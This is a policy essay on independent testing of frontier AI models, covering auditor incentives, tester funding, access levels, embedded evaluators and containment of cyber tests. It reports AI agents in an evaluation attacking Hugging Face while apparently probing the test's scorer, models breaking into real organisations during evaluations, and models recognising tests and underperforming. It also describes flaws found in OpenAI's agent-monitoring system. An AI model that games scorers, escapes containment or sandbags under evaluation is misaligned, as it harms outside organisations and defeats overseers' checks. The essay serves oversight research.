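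Under this system, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

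For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and kept the rest under the old rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, by lottery |
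| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Announced risk of a re-check | None | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks. They visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. These colleges never audited factories of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors for work. Near the end of the trial, they also visited a sample of factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

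Under the old rules, the auditors' figures were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading complies without looking suspiciously good. The colleges found 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks.

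The new rules cut that gap by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of the smoke readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing the firms' terms of work, not from replacing dishonest auditors.

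The factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. According to Duflo and colleagues, this is because honest reports worried only the factories that expected a penalty, and the regulator mostly saved severe penalties for extreme polluters. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

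The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. An auditor whose work was not re-checked could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without the lottery, auditors known for leniency would keep attracting customers. If the lottery came with too low a fee, auditors could not afford to do the work.

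### What carries over to AI

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI testers rotate between developers after a set period. Before the trial, Gujarat already certified its auditors and limited how long an audit firm could serve the same factory, but neither rule stopped the false reports. A law that accredited and rotated AI testers but let developers choose and pay them would resemble Gujarat's failed system.

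A tester's incentive to please its customers may be stronger in AI because there are so few of them. One audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 factories a year, so losing one meant losing about 7% of its work. A tester that earned equally from five frontier developers would lose 20% of its income if one left. But a well-known tester also has more reputation to lose than one of the dozens of audit firms in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives better incentives in concentrated markets, but think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need oversight.

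Cheating is also harder to detect when there are few test reports. A cluster of readings just under the limit revealed the cheating by Gujarat auditors, but it was visible only across hundreds of readings. A regulator that receives a few dozen AI test reports a year will probably never see such a pattern, so it will have to re-check individual results.

Re-checks are easier for AI in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first tester examined, whereas pollution can change in the days between two visits. With so few reports, a regulator could also re-check far more than 20% of them. But the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, while two AI testers who build their own harnesses may get very different scores without anyone cheating. To tell dishonesty from a difference in method, the second tester would have to begin with the first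 one's code, settings and logs.

A lottery works only if several testers can do the work. If only one laboratory can run a serious test on biological weapons, a lottery changes nothing. Even four testers would help. If only one of the four were lenient, a developer with a free choice would always use that one, while a lottery would assign it a quarter of the time. If the regulator drew two of the four for every model, at least one would always be strict, and a disagreement between them would be a reason to look closer.

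Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. AI testers probably need that time, since every developer has its own tools and training methods. But during a longer assignment, testers and staff get to know one another, and a tester may come to see the developer's problems as its own.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Amodei wants a regulator for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on a new airliner on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees represented the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided on their promotions.

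Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee investigated the aircraft's certification and concluded in their September 2020 final report that the FAA's arrangement with Boeing created inherent conflicts of interest. They described several occasions when employees authorised to act for the FAA had not alerted it to possible safety problems.

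Besides delegation, the investigators blamed pressure to finish the aircraft quickly, faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, and information that Boeing kept from the FAA. They also reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers at Boeing's request. So even a government body may come to depend on the company it regulates, particularly when the company has most of the expertise.

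An AI regulator short of staff would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because a developer's employees could save it months of work by running tests and sending in the results. The Boeing case shows that these employees need a way to report problems without going through their managers, and that someone outside the company should repeat part of their work.

### How three AI testers handle money and publication

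AI testers have not agreed on how to handle the problem of payment. METR describes its income on its page about the organisation. Apollo Research sets out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and MINT Research describes AVERI's rules.

| | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | None | Fees at a fair market rate | No cash from frontier companies or their executives |
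| Other support from developers | Free tokens and access to models | No grants or investments outside its contracts | Free credits for using models |
| Publication | Publishes research and assessments, and discloses remaining conflicts of interest | Keeps a project private unless there is a case for sharing it | Gave Google a confidential report in its 2026 trial |

METR is funded mainly by donations and also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, and that clients should pay them until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. It refuses any fee that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

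Free tokens are worth less than they may appear, since most of AISI's cyber tests were cheap to run. But a tester cannot buy access to an unreleased model. Refusing payment from developers, as METR does, protects a tester from financial pressure, but a developer that disliked the tester's last report could still deny it access to the next model.

Apollo's caution about publication makes sense because its results could help somebody do harm, and misuse testers need the same caution. But when a paid tester publishes nothing about a model, readers cannot tell whether the finding was dangerous, unremarkable or embarrassing to the client. A short public notice that the test took place, with the reason for withholding the rest, would remove some of the doubt.

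### Who should pay

There is a fair argument for charging the developer, which creates the risk and profits from the model. Funding for testing would also grow with the number of releases. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support, by contrast, as unpredictable and too small for a field that needs to expand.

The counterargument is that a fee can influence a tester even if no contract links it to the findings. If a tester earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last another three years, a harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points costs it $1.8 million in expected income. Apollo's rule against outcome-based fees does not remove that cost. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it, and ignored signs of fraud.

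Developers could pay for testing without choosing the testers. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the testers. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million on the figures they used in 2025. They take some encouragement from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers, and it grew into a system that now covers cars and medical devices.

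Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, set up the fund, which is a weak point in the proposal. Companies that contribute voluntarily can threaten to stop. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and a board without a developers' majority would make it harder for developers to steer the choice of testers. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI and used to work at OpenAI, favours a similar principle, which he puts as "auditees can pay but not select". According to MINT Research, he is most confident of the more modest claim that an explicit policy is better than drifting into dependence on the companies' money.

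Taxes can also fund testing. A government laboratory does not depend on developers for its next contract, and it can handle classified material. Public bodies, especially AISI, already do some of the best misuse testing.

### Independence from government

A government has its own interests, however. It may want its country's AI companies to beat foreign ones. An intelligence agency that tests a model's hacking skills may also want to use those skills. Politicians can reward or punish particular companies, and they can silence a laboratory they fund. For example, the White House reportedly told the American testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

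Private testers are not fully free from this pressure. AISI helps fund METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control. This money does not tie METR to any developer, but the contract could be awkward if METR were asked to judge the Office's methods, since it would be reviewing advice it had been paid to give.

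Private donors have views as well. METR and Apollo Research both exist because their founders and supporters worry about catastrophic harm from AI, and a frightening result tends to increase interest in their work. A developer might therefore reasonably fear that they are biased towards finding danger. As with leniency, the remedy is for a tester with different sponsors to repeat the test.

A tester is therefore safer with several funders than with one. Testers in different countries can also check one another's work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies from ten members, and a minister who pressured one of them could not easily pressure the other nine. These checks work only if developers give their models to testers in more than one country.

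### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company with much the same access as its staff. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

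1. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent, control their own text, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies must not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on what they find.
2. Each company should bring in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
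3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their evidence. The company may ask for redactions only within a time limit, and only to protect things such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
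5. Evaluators should have the access that the company's own senior risk assessors have, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

These conditions offer their strongest protection on publication. A right to publish with narrow, time-limited redactions would prevent a developer from suppressing a result or delaying it until interest has faded. Requiring disclosure of the terms would let readers see when a developer had narrowed the scope of the testing.

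The letter asks for much less on payment and selection than the Gujarat trial would suggest is needed. It lets a developer choose its evaluators, and pay them a fixed fee if the two have no other significant business together. Its demand for secure funding after a bad report could in practice require a pooled fund or long contracts, but the signatories do not specify a mechanism. They do not restrict evaluators from later taking jobs at the companies. They also set no condition on pressure from governments, so a tester could meet nearly all of the list even if a ministry owned it and edited its reports.

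The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete and want such conditions turned into enforceable standards. They cite as an example AEF-1, a set of terms to which METR contributed, according to METR's *Careers* page. They name no penalty for a company that ignores the conditions, and a private letter could hardly impose one. Some signatories, including Brundage and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, run organisations that would get more work if developers agreed. That is a reason to examine the conditions on their merits. At least one condition, the ban on outcome-based pay, restrains the testers themselves.

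### The cost of strict rules

The strictest independence rules could leave nobody to do the testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It also argues that outside tests can complement internal testing but not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems deeply. Both points are true, even though the Forum represents developers, who have an interest in keeping control of testing, and the paper describes them as choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

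The developer's staff know the system well, which is a reason to have them help with a test, and perhaps run a good part of it, but not a reason to let them decide what the result shows. The Forum itself separates three uses of outsiders: confirming the developer's work, testing its claims by other methods, and adding expertise or spare hands. The person who tells a regulator that a model is below the threshold needs to be strictly independent, but a biologist hired to write questions for an internal test does not.

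A law could apply its strictest independence rules to the people who sign the finding and looser ones to everyone else. The signers would hold no shares in any developer and have no part in choosing their assignments. Former employees of developers and specialists who hold shares could still advise, if the report named them and stated their interests. This would keep more of the scarce experts available than a general ban would.

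Rules about testers' later jobs involve a similar trade-off. Barring testers from joining a company for two years after they test it would make it harder for the company to win their goodwill with the prospect of a salary, but it would also put off young researchers who want to keep that option. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, has written that understanding developers' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work at the companies, so METR has to compete with those companies for staff. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI laboratories. An independent tester, whether funded by donors, a levy or taxpayers, will have to match the pay of some of the richest employers in the world.

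## Access, competence and safe conduct

Even an independent, well-paid tester can report only on what the developer lets it examine. Anyone with an ordinary account can test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack. If the chatbot refuses, the tester still doesn't know whether the model could have helped. To find out, the tester needs a version that the public can't use, and the developer decides who gets one.

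### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. It grades access to the model as black-box (the tester sends inputs and reads outputs), grey-box (the tester also gets a limited view of the internals, or can train the model further) and white-box (the tester can see and change everything). Each addition lets a misuse tester answer a different question.

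| What the tester gets | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| An ordinary account | What will the product do for a member of the public? |
| A version without refusals or filters | What could the model do for an attacker who got past the safeguards? |
| The model's unedited written reasoning | Did the model fail for lack of ability or for some other reason? |
| The response of each filter | Which safeguard stopped a harmful request? |
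| Permission to train the model further | What could an attacker turn the model into? |
| The weights and internal activity | Does the model have an ability that no instruction has brought out? |
| Company records and staff | Are the safeguards on wherever people use the model? |

An ordinary account usually becomes available only at release, when criminals can get one too. It also limits how many requests a tester can send, which may be too few for a reliable result.

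A model version without refusals is the basic tool for measuring misuse potential, but Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box access because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. "Black-box access" can therefore mean anything from early access to the public chatbot to a model with every safeguard off. If a law required black-box access without specifying which kind, a developer could comply by offering only early access to the public chatbot.

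OpenAI went well beyond that in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to a questionnaire on risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication.

A model's written reasoning helps testers interpret its failures. If a model stops halfway through a simulated attack, its reasoning may show whether it ran out of ideas, misread an error message, or decided the exercise was wrong. Only the first is much evidence that the model lacks the ability. However, models may leave out their real reasons, as Steinhardt's remark about test recognition suggests.

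Grey-box access can include the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a particular harmful answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 70%. The probability of the whole answer is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so a tester who only prompted the model would see it about once in 1,250 attempts. A tester with access to the probabilities can calculate this figure in a single pass through the model. But this works only for an answer the tester already has in mind, and thousands of other wordings might help an attacker just as much.

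A tester who can see how the filters respond can check each safeguard separately. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and gets no answers. The model may have refused all 100, or it may have answered 90 and a filter blocked those answers. The tester can't distinguish these cases from outside. In the second case, the product depends almost entirely on one filter, and anyone whose account bypasses that filter has access to a dangerous model.

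Permission to train a model further matters for open models and for closed ones that customers can fine-tune through the developer's own service. White-box access goes further by letting a tester alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which altering activations uncovered abilities that questions had missed entirely. This could be particularly useful when a model detects that it is being tested and underperforms.

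Deeper access also creates more danger. A dishonest tester could use the version without refusals for a real attack. Token probabilities can help a rival work out a model's architecture, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct parts of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and having testers work through a controlled interface or on company premises.

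### Information and time

Testers need some information that they can't get from the model's answers. For instance, a tester who knows that the developer left virology papers out of the training data should check whether a little further training restores the knowledge. Testers also need the company's internal results. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. This was better than nothing, but full transcripts would have let METR judge how hard OpenAI's staff had tried in their own tests.

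Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and try basic instructions, but usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. More time can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during testing. To account for such changes, testers could repeat a sample of their tests on the final version.

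The paper combines the three parts into access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

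By the last criterion, nearly every test under Amodei's proposed law would need AL3, because the law would make release depend on the results. A regulator could reasonably ask for less in some cases. For example, white-box access would add little to a laboratory trial with novices, because the trial measures what people manage to do with the model's advice. This access is more useful when a tester wants to rely on a low score.

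### How far a reader can trust an audit

A tester would have needed company records to discover that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. Even full access to a model would not have shown this.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, including misuse. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

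Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they equate with the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, which involves more private information and relies less on the company's statements. They say the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Even full access to a model may not let a tester verify the developer's claims about it. A tester might study every weight and still have to take the developer's word that customers are using the same model. Auditors cannot yet rule out deception by a determined developer, so a law passed now would have to rely partly on penalties for misleading testers.

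METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early example of assessing companies instead of single models. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report, for which the companies approved the private facts that could be included. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. That schedule would also suit misuse tests, because a company can switch off a filter at any time.

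### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators get closer to a company than any other outside testers. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Tests of the final version also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

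METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had already tried a small version. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used stayed in the building.

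The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches. A tester whose access ends with the report cannot check whether the developer acted on it.

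In September Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would also give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would take part.

- Apollo Research would send six people for four months. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), lists four questions, all about whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It plans two public reports.
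- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, with access to versions of the model from different stages of the run and to monitoring records. It would set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on agreeing a scope.
- Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
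- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns.

Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than like an outside check. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, compares it to contract work for OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and pays for computing, but does not otherwise pay Transluce. From early December, Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. It can ask for more, and will report its requests and what OpenAI declined.

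Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of private information. Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if they include its most serious finding. The full version, which includes those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear complaints about access.

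### Speaking to staff

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may consult, though Apollo Research can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

If an employee outside the approved group approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi quotes, also prevent it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

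Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo Research could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were outside its scope, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report that it had asked and how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not mention the monitor. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that an embedded evaluator is there to collect.

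Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". She objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, and they argued that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for improperly sharing information during outside safety work, which could make remaining employees nervous about talking to evaluators even when they have permission. Former employees may have grievances, but these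 three know what OpenAI's internal records contain and what an evaluator without access to Slack would miss.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

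An evaluator who works with several developers could carry secrets from one to another, which justifies some limits on copying and publishing. It is a weaker reason for developers to choose which employees an evaluator may hear from, since an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on a company device poses much the same risk whoever they talk to.

Within three weeks, the argument had moved on to scope. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

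Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the pilot could hardly answer Apollo Research's third question, about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. A regulator could prevent such disputes by setting the scope itself and publishing it before the work starts.

### What this work leaves out

All four projects mainly concern alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, rather than whether criminals could misuse it. The two overlap somewhat, since a monitor that catches a disobedient agent may also catch one controlled by a hacker. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

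For misuse, that check may be the most useful thing an embedded evaluator could do. The evaluator could read the list of accounts exempt from the biology filters, count the alerts that nobody investigated, and ask the people who handle them how often they reinstate suspended customers. This work requires customer records, but not access to the weights or training code. The AI Evaluator Forum's fifth condition excludes sensitive customer records, so a misuse evaluator would probably have to use records from which the company had removed names and private details.

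Government bodies have come closer than the private testers to this kind of work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes the company's voluntary arrangements with the American and British testing bodies. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes in more detail how AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI shared its internal policies, the reasoning of the monitoring models, and versions of the systems with some protections removed. The two sides met weekly, and AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its engineering and policy enforcement and retrained models.

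This arrangement let AISI test a repair as well as report a fault. It also made AISI something of a partner in building the safeguards, so a regulator might want different people to decide whether the finished safeguards are good enough.

### What competence takes

Access is of little use to testers who can't interpret what they find. CAISI, the American body, examined ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first its team thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents, creating an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI credits the team's mix of expertise in ordinary cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents. A team with expertise only in ordinary cybersecurity might well have reported the flaws as harmless.

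Few organisations have this mix. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had used the American and British institutes and three private testers (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular) to test its o3 model. The American institute covered cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one covered at least cyber and chemical capabilities. METR and Apollo Research are known mainly for studying how AI systems behave on their own, so losing any of the other three would leave a noticeable gap in misuse testing.

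Staff time varies enormously between projects. Multiplying the number of people by the working days gives a rough upper limit on the effort in each:

| Project at OpenAI in 2026 | People | Length | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Hugging Face attack | 3 | 6 days on site | 18 |
| METR and Redwood's review of the monitors | 2 | 3 weeks | about 32 |
| Apollo Research's pilot, as planned | 6 | 4 months | about 520 |

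The three reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had a total of 18 person-days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only two days on site at first and that OpenAI later invited them back twice. The agents in the incident had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading those at one a minute would take a person about 146 eight-hour days, roughly eight times the reviewers' total.

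They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". So a regulator that sets a deadline should ask how much material there will be to read. Twenty business days may be more than enough for a benchmark but far too short for a year of customer logs.

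Testers can save time by reading a random sample of messages to measure common faults. If 1% of 70,000 messages reveal a problem, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if only seven messages matter, the same sample will miss all of them about 97% of the time. Finding such rare faults calls for a targeted search by someone who knows what to look for.

### Why some testers need security clearance

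Most misuse testing, including the Active Site trial, requires no government secrets. Testers need security clearance when the questions, the comparison or the result is secret.

The questions in a classified cyber test, such as the NSA's, might reveal an intelligence agency's methods. Even when the questions are not secret, judging how much a model adds to what attackers can already do can require classified information. Suppose a model finds a seemingly new way into a common kind of server. An outside expert can confirm that it works, but perhaps only someone with access to classified records knows whether hostile states have been using it for years. If they have, the model adds little to those states' abilities, though it may still add a great deal to everyone else's.

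In biology, a test result may itself be sensitive. Published papers can describe most of a dangerous process but omit one step, and reporting that a model supplied the missing step would reveal which step matters. Testers without security-cleared staff could still elicit such a result by accident, so they need to arrange beforehand who would receive it.

However, requiring clearance shrinks an already small pool of testers. Foreign specialists may be ineligible, checks take time, and scientists who cannot publish may prefer another job. The developer's engineers may also need clearance before a tester can explain to them what their model did. It would therefore make sense to keep the classified part of a test small and let uncleared testers do the rest.

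### When a test reaches real systems

If the barriers around a cyber test fail, the tester or the developer may cause the harm that the test was meant to predict.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents, which it believed it had isolated, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

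None of these incidents was misuse in the strict sense, because nobody intended the harm. The lack of intent did not reduce the harm to the people whose systems the models entered. They had not agreed to take part in a test and had no say in how carefully anyone ran it.

A small chance of escape also adds up over many runs. If each run had a 0.1% chance of reaching an outside system, 1,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. METR uses roughly that many runs to measure one model. A second barrier would greatly reduce this risk if the two failed independently, but they may not, because a model skilled enough to get through the first may also get through the second.

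### The duties of a tester

The terms OpenAI has since offered embedded evaluators deal mostly with its own information. Its protocols cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and a responsible disclosure period before publication. Its earlier pilot with METR and Redwood used escorts and company devices. Charnock and colleagues list further measures from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a visitor opens, and "least privilege", under which each person sees only what their role requires.

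Least privilege is hard to reconcile with employee-like access. Least privilege works well if a tester has a fixed list of questions, but evaluators looking for unexpected problems cannot say in advance which files they will need. One compromise would be to let evaluators search widely but copy almost nothing, and to log what they read.

All these measures protect the developer's secrets, and some also keep dangerous models and findings out of the wrong hands. They don't protect outside organisations whose servers a test might reach. To protect them, a law would need separate duties for whoever runs the test, whether a developer or an independent tester. Whoever runs it would have to list the systems the model may touch, and try to break the barriers themselves before putting a model behind them. They would also need a person or program that can stop a run at once. If something went wrong,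 they would have to tell the affected organisation promptly, even if their own investigation was unfinished.

Testers who follow the rules also need some protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted legal safe harbours for auditing and safety research done in good faith, provided the auditor follows established best practice. Without that condition, people harmed by a careless tester could have nobody to sue.

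Strict containment makes a test less realistic. Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and study their targets. A model in a sealed network can do none of this, so it may fail tasks it could complete for a criminal, and the regulator may clear a dangerous model. Internet access makes the score more informative, but it also means a mistake can hurt somebody.

Testers can narrow the gap by copying the useful parts of the internet into the sealed network, including manuals, common software and imitation websites. This takes work, and the copies go out of date. A model may also detect the imitation websites and behave differently. Testers could instead split the test in two. The model would carry out the attack in the sealed network with its refusals off, and a separate test with a live connection would cover only harmless skills, such as finding the right documentation.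 Testers would then have to estimate how the two results combine.

Biology testers long ago chose safety over realism. The Active Site trial, for instance, used a harmless substitute for a dangerous virus. Cyber testers have had more freedom because testing on a simulated network costs little and usually hurts nobody. After the summer of 2026, they have good reason to accept somewhat less realistic tests, and regulators can compensate by setting a lower threshold.

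## Who may test, license and block

A regulator can lower a threshold only if a law gives it the power to set one. Laws on testing can also grant the power to require a test, decide who may run it, and act on the result. Under American law on children's products, Congress itself requires makers to send toys to an outside laboratory, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides which laboratories it will accept and can seek the recall of a dangerous toy. The maker picks one of the accepted laboratories and pays it.

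Most outside testers of AI work without any of these powers behind them. If companies act on the testers' findings anyway, lawmakers could do without a power to block models and avoid the dangers of that power.

### Testing without power

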